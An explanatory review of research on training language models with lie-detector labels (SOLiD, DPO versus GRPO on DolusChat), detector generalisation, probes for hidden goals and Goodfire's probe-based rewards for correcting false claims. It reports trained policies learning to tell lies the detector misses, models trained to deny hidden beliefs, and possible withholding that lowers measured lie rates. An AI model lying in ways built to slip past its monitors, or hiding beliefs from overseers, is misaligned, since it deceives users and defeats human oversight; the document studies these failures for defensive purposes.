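Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, which produced the reference model for the KL penalty. It was then trained with DPO on the pairs, or with GRPO on its own new responses. For GRPO, a separate reward model trained on the same pairs scored each new response. The GRPO policy therefore received scores only from a model that had learned to imitate the reviewers' choices, never from the detector itself.

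GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies' responses were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 91. After rechecking the nine disagreements, they decided that GPT-4o had been right in three, which would put its accuracy at about 94%.

### When lying pays

A fixed rule stood in for the human reviewers. It gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful response 1, and a lie that the detector caught −1. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rewards into the chance that a lie beats the truthful response in the same pair:

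$$P(\text{undetected lie wins})=\sigma(2-1)\approx 0.73,\qquad P(\text{caught lie wins})=\sigma(-1-1)\approx 0.12.$$

The paper's text gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives a different value. A difference of three points would give 5%, so Cundy and Gleave may have mistakenly compared a caught lie with an undetected one. In *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the work, the truth beats a caught lie 88% of the time, so the lie wins 12% of the time. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, also gives about 12%.

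These rewards make it possible to work out when lying would pay for a policy that has no idea which lies the detector will catch. If the detector's TPR is $t$, such a policy earns an average reward of

$$-1\cdot t+2\,(1-t)=2-3t.$$

The truth always earns 1, so lying blindly pays only if $t$ is below 1/3, or about 0.33. Preferences give a similar answer. A blind lie wins more than half of its comparisons only if

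$$0.12\,t+0.73\,(1-t)>0.5,$$

which requires $t$ to be below about 0.38. Cundy and Gleave give the formula for the average reward but not these two break-even points, which are a separate calculation from their numbers.

The table compares the calculation with the lie rates measured after GRPO training. The measured rates listed at 70% and 85% are for the ranges 60–70% and above 80%.

| Detector's TPR | Average reward for lying blindly | Comparisons won by lying blindly | Measured GRPO lie rate |
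|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.95 | 52% | about 85% |
| 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| 70% | −0.10 | 30% | over 85% |
| 85% | −0.55 | 21% | under 25% |
| 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

At TPRs of 57% and 70%, a policy that lied without regard to the detector would have received much less reward than an honest one, yet the GRPO policies lied almost all the time. This suggests that they had learned which lies the detector misses. The TPR is the share of the dataset's lies that the detector catches, but a policy that writes its own responses can tell different lies. With these rewards, lying is rewarded more than honesty only if the detector misses at least two-thirds of the policy's lies. When Cundy and Gleave tested the policies with the same threshold as in training, the detector missed nearly all of their lies.

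The same formula shows why a developer might still want a detector. If half of 120,000 responses are lies and the detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, SOLiD needs about 54,600 expensive reviews, including those for training the detector. Checking that many responses at random, nearly half of the total, would also make honesty the better choice for a policy that lies blindly.

SOLiD's advantage over random review appears when lies are rarer. Suppose 10% of responses are deceptive and the developer uses a cheaper detector, trained on 300 examples, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. SOLiD then needs 18,000 expensive reviews, and a blind lie earns −0.4 on average. If the same number of reviews were assigned at random, most lies would go unchecked and a blind lie would earn about 1.5, more than the truth. A variant called SOLiD-Defer needs even fewer expensive reviews because it rejects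 flagged responses without one. All of these savings assume that the policy doesn't adapt to the detector, but the GRPO results show that it can.

### How often the trained models lied

With GRPO, a fairly small change in the detector's TPR separated mostly honest policies from mostly deceptive ones. When the TPR was below roughly 70–75%, more than 85% of responses were deceptive. Above 75%, the lie rate dropped from 45% to as low as 7%. The exact location of the change is uncertain, as Cundy and Gleave put it at a TPR of about 60% in one comparison and expect it to differ between datasets.

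With DPO, the lie rate rose gradually as the detector got weaker. It stayed below 25% at the true positive rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it never exceeded 65%. On average, DPO policies lied about half as often as GRPO policies.

Before any of this training, the original Llama model lied in about 22% of its responses. Many of those lies were trivial or came when the instructions described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie. GRPO with a good detector reduced lying to about a third of its initial rate, while GRPO with a weak one roughly quadrupled it. With DPO, the lie rate was just under 25%, so training on partly deceptive preferences did little harm but didn't make the model more honest.

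A policy can also have a low lie rate without telling users what they need to know. The GPT-4o judge's instructions include examples that count both flat and polite refusals to share information as truthful. A policy could therefore lower its measured lie rate by withholding information, and Cundy and Gleave don't report how often their policies refused. DolusChat has no measure of how useful a response is, so an evasive answer and a full disclosure can receive the same verdict. The refusals in the judge's examples also fit poorly with the purpose of the dataset, whose truthful responses are supposed to reveal the sensitive fact.

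### Why GRPO lied more than DPO

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. Both algorithms start from the same prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, but in GRPO the policy generates eight new responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. If one of the eight is a lie that resembles those the detector missed, it gets the highest score. DPO's fixed pairs can teach the policy that reviewers often preferred lies, but they give it much less information about which lies the detector misses.

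The DPO results fit this account fairly well. If a policy lied as often as lies were preferred in the training data, its lie rate would fall linearly as the detector's TPR rose, from 73% with no detector to 12% with a perfect one. DPO policies were much closer to that line than GRPO policies. At a TPR of 82%, for example, the line gives a lie rate of 23%, and the DPO policy lied in 15% of its responses.

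However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. The GRPO runs included a small bonus for varied output, which encourages more exploration than the algorithm does on its own. The DPO runs included two standard modifications to the loss, one to allow for noisy labels and the other to keep the preferred responses likely. Only GRPO used a reward model. Running DPO repeatedly on the policy's new responses would more cleanly test whether learning from fresh responses makes the difference.

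The detector's TPR matters so much partly because the reward model can learn to favor undetected lies only if the data contains enough of them. Among 58,500 deceptive responses, a detector with a TPR of 70% misses about 17,550, and one with a TPR of 95% misses about 2,925. With fewer examples of undetected lies, the reward model has more difficulty distinguishing them from detected ones, and it tends to treat uncertain cases as lies the detector would catch.

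To test this, Cundy and Gleave trained a stronger reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisier preferences. It identified truthful responses almost perfectly at every TPR, but only about 35% of undetected lies at a TPR of 88%, compared with 55% at a TPR of 70%. GRPO policies trained with this reward model needed a better detector to stay honest, switching from mostly deceptive to mostly honest at a TPR of about 75%. In the same comparison, policies trained with the ordinary reward model switched at about 60%. A more capable reward model can therefore make a given detector less safe to use.

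The follow-up by Hollinsworth and colleagues supports this causal chain. As the detector's true positive rate rose, their reward models became less likely to score an undetected lie above an honest response, and the policies trained on those scores lied less.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model fully explains the policy's lie rate. When the detector's TPR was 70% rather than 88%, the reward model was a little over 50% better at recognizing undetected lies, but the policy's lie rate was about 90% rather than about 25%. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests one possible reason. With the default β of 0.1, it divides the odds of a lie by 7.4 if the lie scores 0.2 points below the truth, and multiplies them by 7.4 if it scores 0.2 points above. A shift of only 0.4 points in the reward model's scores can therefore change the odds of lying by a factor of 55. The paper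 doesn't test this explanation.

### What the KL penalty does

Researchers usually add a KL penalty to keep a model fluent and stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward. In these experiments, the penalty also kept the GRPO policies more honest, but mainly when the detector was mediocre.

At a TPR of about 68%, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the lie rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With β below 0.05, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed. At the lowest values of β, the policy's responses also became repetitive. At a TPR of about 91%, changing β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave think the policies stayed honest at the higher TPR because the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn to favor them, so the policies had little to exploit even when the penalty was weak.

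A simplified example shows how strongly β can affect honesty. Suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie 1% of the time and the truth otherwise, and the reward model scores the lie one point higher. Under the best policy, the lie's share rises to about 7% at β = 0.5 and to more than 99% at β = 0.1. A penalty strong enough to keep the text fluent may therefore be too weak to keep the model honest. Real training is less extreme, because the reward model's scores are only approximate and training stops before the policy reaches this optimum.

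The penalty can only keep a policy close to its reference model's behavior. In these experiments, the reference came from a chat model that Meta had already trained to be honest, and one round of imitating the preferred responses did not make it lie much more. The 25% lie rate under the strongest penalty is close to the original model's 22%, which is consistent with the penalty preserving existing honesty without adding to it. With a deceptive reference model, the same penalty would make honesty harder to learn.

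DPO also uses β, but changing it made no clear difference. At a TPR of about 90%, the DPO policies' lie rate stayed below 10% even with β close to zero.

### Detector scores after training

Cundy and Gleave then compared the detector's scores for three trained policies on the same 100 prompts with its scores for DolusChat's own truthful and deceptive responses.

| Policy | Detector's TPR in training | Lie rate | Detector scores |
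|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, honest | 95% | 8% | Much like those of truthful responses |
| GRPO, deceptive | 57% | 93% | Nearly all below the threshold, but many well above those of truthful responses |
| DPO, mostly honest | 82% | 15% | Higher than those of truthful responses |

After training, a low flag rate can make a deceptive model look honest. At the training threshold, the detector would have flagged almost none of the deceptive GRPO policy's responses, although 93% of them were lies. It would also have flagged few of the honest GRPO policy's responses, so telling the two policies apart required an independent judge, GPT-4o.

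However, the detector still scored the deceptive policy's lies differently from truthful responses. This is probably because the labels depended only on whether a response scored above or below the threshold. A lie just below the threshold received the same reward as one with a score near zero, so training did not push the policy to lower its scores further. Many of its lies therefore scored below the threshold but above typical truthful responses. A developer could catch them by lowering the threshold, but this would also produce more false positives.

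The stricter, lower threshold would work less well for the DPO policy because it would flag many honest responses along with the lies. About 85% of the policy's responses were truthful, but these also scored higher than the dataset's truthful responses. A higher score after training is therefore a reason to check a model with another method, but it doesn't prove that the model is lying.

The lie rates for these policies are rough. With 100 prompts, chance alone gives the honest policy's 8% a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and the judge disagreed with human labels in 9% of cases. Neither problem could account for the difference between 8% and 93%.

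### How closely the experiments match real training

The simulated reviewers are probably the least realistic part of the design. The cheap ones prefer an undetected lie to the truth at a fixed rate of 73%, which is 46 percentage points more often than they prefer the truth. In the real preference data examined in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, preferred responses were more agreeable than rejected ones more often than the reverse, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets. Where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another. Agreeing with a user is different from lying about the contents of a conversation, so these numbers don't show that 73% is too high. They do suggest that the incentive to mislead varies a lot with the reviewers and the questions, which a fixed rule can't capture.

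The experiments also give each response to its own reviewer, whereas a real reviewer would normally compare both responses in a pair. Every pair contains one truthful response and one lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept both choices in their follow-up, though they describe them as unrealistic. In ordinary preference data, many pairs would contain two honest responses of different quality. The main reason to employ cheap reviewers is to judge such pairs, because they can tell whether an honest answer solved the user's problem. Without these pairs, the experiments can't show whether SOLiD improves honesty while keeping the model useful.

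All the results come from DolusChat, where the conversation always contains the information that exposes a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this setting "somewhat contrived" and say a monitor that just reads the text would outperform a probe there. Probes should be more useful when the text alone can't reveal the lie, as when a model misreports information stored only inside the model. SOLiD hasn't been tried on such lies.

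The detector's task was easier than it would be in practice, because Cundy and Gleave trained it on the same type of data that it later labelled. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar lies. They collected lies from open models in 12 settings that put the models under pressure, for example by giving them a reason to hide their capabilities. They then trained models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. The AUROC reached 0.95 on types of lies included in training but only 0.70–0.75 on new types. Adding more types of lies to the training data didn't help.

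Those detectors were whole models trained to answer a question about a transcript, so probes might generalize differently. Still, the result suggests how much extra review a weak detector would require. If the scores of lies and of truthful responses followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would have to flag about 63% of truthful responses to catch 90% of lies. Expensive reviewers would then have to check most of the data. Any detector can reach a TPR of 100% by flagging everything, so the difficulty is achieving a high TPR with a false positive rate low enough that the developer can afford the reviews.

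It is also unclear how well the results extend to other models. Cundy and Gleave found no consistent trend among Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, although all three were mostly honest at TPRs above 90%. Probes tend to get clearer signals from larger models, but those models' reward models may need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. The follow-up tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and again found mostly honest policies when the TPR was high. Cundy and Gleave also caution that the results might differ if the starting model had no chat training.

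SOLiD uses the detector only to label data, so its results provide little evidence about the effects of putting a detector's score directly into the reward. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studies that case.

### Recommendations for developers

Cundy and Gleave conclude that labelling with a lie detector is safest under four conditions:

- The detector's TPR is above 90% on the kind of data the developer will actually use.
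- The training algorithm is off-policy, like DPO, and doesn't encourage exploration.
- A strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to a trusted, honest reference model.
- A separate monitor, with no role in labelling, checks whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

The evidence is strongest for the first. With a TPR above 90%, GRPO policies were mostly honest and the strength of the KL penalty mattered much less. The second and third offer some protection if the detector is worse than expected, but a developer under pressure to improve performance may be reluctant to accept either. On-policy methods generally produce better models than DPO, and Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models are using ever smaller KL penalties (β).

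The fourth condition is necessary because developers can measure a detector's TPR only on lies they already have. GRPO policies can produce new lies, and a detector that catches 70% of the old ones may catch almost none of the new ones. In these experiments, GPT-4o could serve as the separate monitor because it had the facts needed to judge each response. Outside DolusChat, developers would often need expert reviewers, though the reviewers could check a small sample of the finished model's responses instead of the whole training set.

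## Lie-detector labelling in larger models and with mismatched data

Cundy and Gleave trained GRPO policies with at most 8 billion parameters, and they trained their detector on the same kind of data that it later labelled. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested SOLiD on five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion, and they also tried detectors trained on other datasets. Larger models ended up more honest, but mismatched data could make the detector flag so many honest responses that it no longer saved reviewers much work.

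### Why the effect of size was hard to predict

Larger models tend to give better detectors. In tests by Cundy and Gleave, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. At a given false positive rate, a better detector catches more lies, so cheap reviewers have fewer chances to reward a lie.

However, larger reward models may also learn from fewer undetected lies that reviewers prefer such lies, and a larger policy may be better at exploiting that preference. The 2025 study found no clear trend across a narrower range of model sizes.

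Hollinsworth and colleagues compared models at five fixed TPRs, from 0.6 to 0.99. They trained the policies with a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model. With the TPR fixed, a better detector produces fewer false positives but doesn't catch more of the lies in the training data. Any gain in honesty therefore has to come mostly from something other than catching more lies.

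### Less undetected deception in larger models

At a TPR of 0.99, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline was statistically significant at TPRs of 0.8 and above, even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained only once per setting. At lower TPRs, the evidence for a decline was marginal and depended on including that model. The Qwen models showed a clear decline at TPRs of 0.9 and 0.99 but no significant trend at 0.7 or below.

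A response counts as "undetected" here if GPT-4o judged it deceptive and the probe scored it below 0.999, whatever threshold the detector used for labelling. In the 2025 experiments, the 0.999 cutoff caught about 80% of the dataset's lies. A detector set to catch 99% would use a lower threshold, so it would flag some of the responses counted here as undetected.

Much of the improvement with size was present before training. The smallest untrained models gave deceptive responses about 80% of the time, often because they made things up, while the largest gave them less than 20% of the time. The KL penalty then kept each policy close to its starting point. Across 14 groups of experiments, the reference model's deception and the reward model's preference for undetected lies both predicted how deceptive the final policy would be, usually to a similar degree. This analysis is only suggestive, because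 model size could affect all three.

As Hollinsworth and colleagues had feared, larger reward models more reliably scored undetected lies above honest responses at TPRs of 0.8 and below. The larger models' greater initial honesty seems to have outweighed this. SOLiD also helped, because at TPRs of 0.9 and above, the larger policies produced less undetected deception than their reference models had.

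A larger policy did not make up for a weak detector. In one run where the detector's true positive rate was 0.6, a 70-billion-parameter policy gave deceptive responses to 78% of the test prompts.

The new experiments also used a stricter judge. Under Cundy and Gleave's instructions, GPT-4o often rated misleading omissions as truthful. Under the new instructions, leaving out important details counts as deceptive. For one 8-billion-parameter policy trained at a TPR of 0.7, the change raised the measured deception rate from 57.5% to 74.0%. A person reviewed the 33 responses on which the two versions disagreed and agreed with the stricter one on 28 of them. The lie rates in the 2025 study may therefore be too low.

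The stricter judge also has an "ambiguous" category for refusals and unclear answers, which received only 4.6% of responses across all experiments. Refusals therefore probably don't explain much of the measured honesty, although one example in the judge's instructions still treats a polite refusal as truthful.

### Rejecting flagged responses without review

SOLiD-Defer gives every flagged response a reward of −1 without review, whether or not it is a lie. In the earlier example where SOLiD needed about 54,600 expensive reviews, Cundy and Gleave calculate that SOLiD-Defer would avoid 48,600 of them, leaving the 6,000 needed to train the detector.

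SOLiD and SOLiD-Defer differ only in how they reward honest responses that the detector wrongly flags. Such a response keeps its reward of 1 under SOLiD but receives −1 under SOLiD-Defer. If the detector also flags the lie in the same pair, SOLiD-Defer gives both responses the same reward, so each is equally likely to be preferred. If the detector misses the lie, the lie is preferred 95% of the time under SOLiD-Defer, compared with 73% under SOLiD.

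When false positives are rare, few labels change. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the matched detector wrongly flagged only 10.3% of honest responses even when set to catch every lie. In these conditions, SOLiD-Defer produced about as much undetected deception as SOLiD, roughly 10–20% at true positive rates of 0.9 and above. Its results were noisier at lower rates.

It is less clear whether the match breaks down when false positives are common. Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again at TPRs between 90% and 100%, where false positives became more frequent, and one policy trained at 95% lied much more than the others. They suggested that the wrongly flagged responses gave the reward model extra information about the detector. In a summary of the later study, Hollinsworth and colleagues also say that the match depends on a low false positive rate. But in their paper, SOLiD-Defer still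 matched SOLiD when a poorly matched detector wrongly flagged about half of honest responses.

The labels could remain useful because, under the reward formula, the honest response can still win most comparisons. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 99% and its errors on the two responses in a pair are independent. Under SOLiD, the honest response wins about 87% of comparisons. Under SOLiD-Defer, it wins 84% if the FPR is 10% and 69% if the FPR is 50%. The signal is much weaker at the higher FPR, and it disappears if the detector flags everything.

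Cundy and Gleave describe another problem that can occur even when the lie rate is low. If the detector catches every lie but also flags many honest responses, the best strategy under SOLiD-Defer is to tell the truth in a way the detector doesn't flag. The policy would be honest, but the detector would be less useful for monitoring it later. The policy could also learn to withhold honest disclosures that the detector tends to flag.

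### Detectors trained on other datasets

A developer may not have labelled lies from the task at hand, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on two other datasets and used those detectors to label DolusChat. MASK has 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to deceive. In one, a company's customer service chatbot is asked about a known battery defect. TrueFalseFacts has 612 simple statements, and half are false, such as "the daisy is the world's largest flower".

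The policies trained with these detectors were about as honest as those trained with the matched one, especially at high TPRs. But a worse detector can reach the same TPR only by flagging a larger share of honest responses. The table shows the results at a TPR of 0.9, using rates from the summary by Hollinsworth and colleagues.

| Detector's training data | Model family | Honest responses flagged | Unnecessary reviews per 10,000 honest responses |
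|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat (matched) | Llama | 0.3% | 30 |
| DolusChat (matched) | Qwen | 1.9% | 190 |
| MASK | Llama | 3.7% | 370 |
| TrueFalseFacts | Llama | 14% | 1,400 |
| MASK | Qwen | 43–67% | 4,300–6,700 |

Suppose there are also 1,000 lies among the responses, and each detector catches 900 of them. Reviewers using the matched Llama detector would check 930 responses, nearly all of them lies. With the worst Qwen detector, they would check 7,600 of the 11,000 responses, and only 12% of those would be lies. Checking all 11,000 would take about 45% more work and would also find the 100 lies the detector misses.

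False positives matter even more when lies are rare. If there were 100 lies for every 10,000 honest responses, the matched Qwen detector would catch 90 of them and raise 190 false alarms. DolusChat's short responses are cheap to check, but Cundy estimates that reviewing a coding agent's transcript would cost more than $1,000. Even at $1,000 per review, 30 false alarms would cost $30,000 and 6,700 would cost $6.7 million. SOLiD-Defer avoids that expense but puts the same errors into the training labels.

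Without labelled lies from the new task, a developer also couldn't measure the detector's TPR there. A threshold that catches 90% of the lies in MASK might catch far fewer elsewhere.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve transfer by adding a question about whether the response was truthful, followed by the answer "Yes", before reading the model's activations. For Llama, this greatly improved the detector trained on TrueFalseFacts and slightly improved the one trained on MASK. For Qwen, it made detectors worse. They advise developers to invest in varied training data that represents the target task, which they consider more important than using a larger model.

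### Pre-written and self-generated text

Data on the same topic can also be mismatched if a different model wrote it. Other companies' models wrote DolusChat's responses, but a developer would often train a model on text that model had generated. To create this kind of data, Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models answer the DolusChat prompts, often with an added instruction to deceive, and used a judge to verify one truthful and one deceptive response for each prompt.

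A detector trained on the pre-written responses flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful responses at high true positive rates (TPRs). Training the detector on self-generated text largely fixed this for the 70-billion-parameter model, where the detector's false positive rate stayed close to the original level up to a TPR of 0.9. But the 8-billion-parameter policies were still less honest when trained on self-generated text, whichever detector labelled it.

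Even a detector trained on a model's own text may miss lies the model tells without being instructed to deceive. Most of the self-generated lies followed such instructions. In the held-out test data, only 271 of 2,979 lies from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one did not. The detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's. It scored an uninstructed lie higher than a truthful response to the same prompt only 53–72% of the time, depending on the model and the detector's training data.

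Some of these lies were borderline cases that disclosed the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful response did, so Hollinsworth and colleagues don't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But it does mean that we can infer little from a TPR of 99% on instructed lies about how well the detector would catch the subtler lies a model might tell without being instructed to. Hopkins and colleagues, whose detectors also learned from models' own lies, similarly found that transfer to new types of lies depended more on surface similarity than on whether the model was deceiving.

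### Reasoning models and checkable tasks

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test SOLiD on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Those chains of thought might make lies harder for a probe to detect, but they also give monitors something else to read. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When the models had been told to lie, the detectors generally did better on the more capable ones.

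Cooney and colleagues then trained reasoning models to hold a hidden belief, such as that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. On these models, the detectors based on activations or token probabilities fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because they had selected models whose hidden beliefs were visible there. So the improvement with size may not carry over to lies that models have been trained to tell.

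SOLiD is also untested in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which makes up a growing share of model training. Because a program checks the answers, there may be no preference pairs for the detector to label. A developer would then have to use the detector's output in some other way, such as in the reward.

### Lies that the text cannot reveal

A monitor can find DolusChat's lies just by reading the conversation, which is the most important limitation of these experiments for judging probes. They show how training responds to a detector, but not that the detector needs to be a probe. A probe's main advantage here would be that it takes less compute to run.

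A probe could add more when the same words are a lie from one model and the truth from another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two models that both denied having a hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, so a text monitor had no basis for telling which denial was false. A probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

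This result is much better than the one in *Did you lie?*, even though most of the models with hidden goals came from that study. The newer probes were more complex and were trained on far more data (about 163,000 transcripts). The test also kept only the clearest cases, and the two papers used different measures of accuracy, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Even here, a simpler method worked about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this self-report and 0.908 for the probe. The probe did better on some smaller models in another test, where a hint had led them to change an answer they knew. To show that a probe adds information, researchers therefore need to compare it with the model's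 self-report as well as with a text monitor. *Telling FIBS* makes that comparison only for detection, so it remains unknown which signal would remain more reliable if developers used it to label training data.

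## Rewarding corrections with a probe for false claims

SOLiD uses a probe only to decide who reviews a response. A probe's score can also go straight into the reward, as Papadatos and Freedman showed in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations, using about 400 examples, to recognize sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They then subtracted the probe's score, times a weight, from the ordinary reward. They used this new reward to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments that a chat model wrote on a poem, but didn't train a policy on it. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem under the ordinary reward, but less with the penalty.

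*Features as Rewards*, released by the interpretability company Goodfire in February 2026, trains a model using probes as the main source of reward. The method, RLFR (Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards), teaches the model to correct or withdraw its own false claims. It reduced errors by 58%, but a monitor that interrupts the model as it writes could achieve more than half of that reduction without any training.

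### Four probes and a frozen copy

The experiments use Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google. The prompts come from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 requests for long, detailed answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the set to train probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper's linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method based on repeated sampling.

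To get training data for its own probes, Goodfire had Gemma write four answers to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then listed the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. Of about 5 million claims, it labeled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported (called "false" here), and could not settle the rest.

Gemma could then maintain each false claim, correct it by giving a replacement, or retract it by expressing uncertainty. Goodfire calls these responses interventions. Gemma maintained 39% of the false claims, corrected 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions, which didn't require knowing the right answer, withdrew the right part of the claim.

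These labels trained four probes, which work together in each training step:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers. One probe uses the copy's activations to locate claims, and a second estimates the chance that each claim is false. The system flags claims with an estimate of at least 0.7.
3. The policy writes 32 interventions for each flagged claim.
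4. The frozen copy reads the interventions. A third probe scores the corrections, and a fourth scores the retractions.
5. Training reinforces interventions that earned more than the average for the same claim.

The reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, as Cundy and Gleave's detector did, so training puts no direct pressure on the policy to hide anything in its activations. The policy could still learn to write false corrections that the probes score as true, just as Cundy and Gleave's GRPO policies learned to write lies that the detector missed. One of Goodfire's examples is a failed correction that scored 0.785 out of 1. Whether RLFR leads to honest reporting therefore depends on whether good corrections are easier to learn than bad ones that score well.

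### What the reward pays for

Training a probe to recognize good corrections doesn't teach it to penalize gibberish, so the frozen Gemma also judges each intervention's wording and specificity, though not its truth. An unreadable or badly formatted intervention gets a reward of −0.2. An intervention gets zero reward if it is too vague about what was wrong, mentions the correction exercise itself, or doesn't take the required action.

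Interventions that pass earn a reward based on the probe scores $p_c$ for a correction and $p_r$ for a retraction:

$$r_{\text{correct}}=\operatorname{clip}(p_c),\qquad r_{\text{retract}}=0.65\,\operatorname{clip}(p_r-\lambda).$$

Here "clip" keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. A correction that replaces a specific claim with a less specific one can earn at most 0.65. The number $\lambda$ starts at zero and enforces a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. After each step, it changes by

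$$\Delta\lambda=0.2\,(\hat{r}-0.4),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the share of retractions among the valid interventions. If the share is 60%, $\lambda$ rises by 0.04 and retractions become less rewarding.

Suppose the probe scores a retraction 0.9. With $\lambda$ at zero, the retraction gets a reward of 0.585, so a correction is rewarded more only if it scores above 0.585. The policy should then correct the claims it can probably get right and retract the rest. If $\lambda$ rises to 0.3, the same retraction gets only 0.39, and less certain corrections become worthwhile. The constraint discourages the policy from retracting everything, but could also lead it to guess.

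Goodfire's measurements during training suggest that the policy would otherwise have relied heavily on retractions. The table shows the share of correctly flagged false claims that the policy fixed or properly retracted, averaged over three training runs.

| Training step | Fixed | Properly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% |
| 180 | 12% | 32% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% |

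The policy learned to retract early in training, long before it learned to correct. The sudden change between steps 60 and 96 fits the growth of $\lambda$, although the policy could also have been getting better at corrections by then. The runs also ended with different mixtures of corrections and retractions. One corrected 20% and retracted 29%, while another corrected 13% and retracted 43%.

### Where the 58% comes from

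Goodfire tested the trained model on 999 new prompts. When the monitor flags a claim, the system asks the model for an intervention, inserts it after the claim, and lets the model continue. In one answer, the model wrote that the baseball player Babe Ruth had won 12 World Series titles, some of them as a coach. The inserted correction gave the right number, seven, all as a player. In another answer, the model cited a paper that didn't exist, then said it wasn't familiar with the paper and that the reader should check the citation.

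For the main result, the model wrote 32 interventions for each flagged claim. The system picked the most common action among them, then used the version that the probe scored highest. The table, calculated from Goodfire's detailed results, shows what happened in an average answer.

| Average per answer | Untrained model alone | Untrained, with monitor | Trained model alone | Trained, with monitor |
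|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims written | 17.5 | 13.0 | 15.8 | 9.6 |
| False claims fixed or properly retracted | – | 1.7 | – | 3.1 |
| True claims wrongly changed or withdrawn | – | 0.7 | – | 0.9 |
| Errors left | 17.5 | 12.0 | 15.8 | 7.4 |
| Reduction in errors | – | 31% | 10% | 58% |

The trained model made 10% fewer false claims even when nothing interrupted it. Training had rewarded only the interventions, so this improvement was a side effect. A developer who removed the monitor would keep only this part of the 58% reduction.

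Placing the interventions in the running text accounts for another 35 points, reducing the number of false claims from 15.8 to 9.6. An early correction can prevent later claims from building on the same mistake. It may also make the model more careful in general, because the text before each new sentence includes expressions of doubt about earlier claims.

The second effect is probably large. With the monitor, the untrained model properly handled only about a fifth of its correctly flagged errors, but it went on to write a quarter fewer false claims than without interruptions. Frequent interruptions seem to make a model more cautious even when its corrections are poor.

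The remaining 13 points come from the interventions themselves. They dealt with 3.1 false claims per answer, but the model also changed or withdrew 0.9 true claims, which count as new errors.

The fairest baseline for the training is the untrained model with the same monitor and inserted interventions, which already reduced errors by 31%. Training increased that reduction by about 27 points. Choosing among 32 interventions contributed little, since the trained model reduced errors by about 57% with just one.

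The monitor also limits how much the system can correct. With inserted interventions, its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.56, so for every 100 false claims it caught 56 and raised about 10 false alarms. The probe that judges claims reached an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, where Gemini had already located the claims. In use, it depends on the first probe to locate them, and both probes read the trained model's activations. Of the false claims the monitor caught, the model fixed only 22%, properly retracted 36%, and handled 42% badly.

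### Testing for withholding

Without interventions, the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce its errors just by making fewer claims. The number of claims not judged false rose from 46.0 to 47.6 per answer. This count includes claims that Gemini couldn't settle, so the increase in true claims is uncertain. With inserted interventions, the total fell to 59.1, but the number not judged false rose further, to 49.5. By this measure, RLFR does much better than the version of factuality tuning that uses model confidence, which lost correct claims on biographies.

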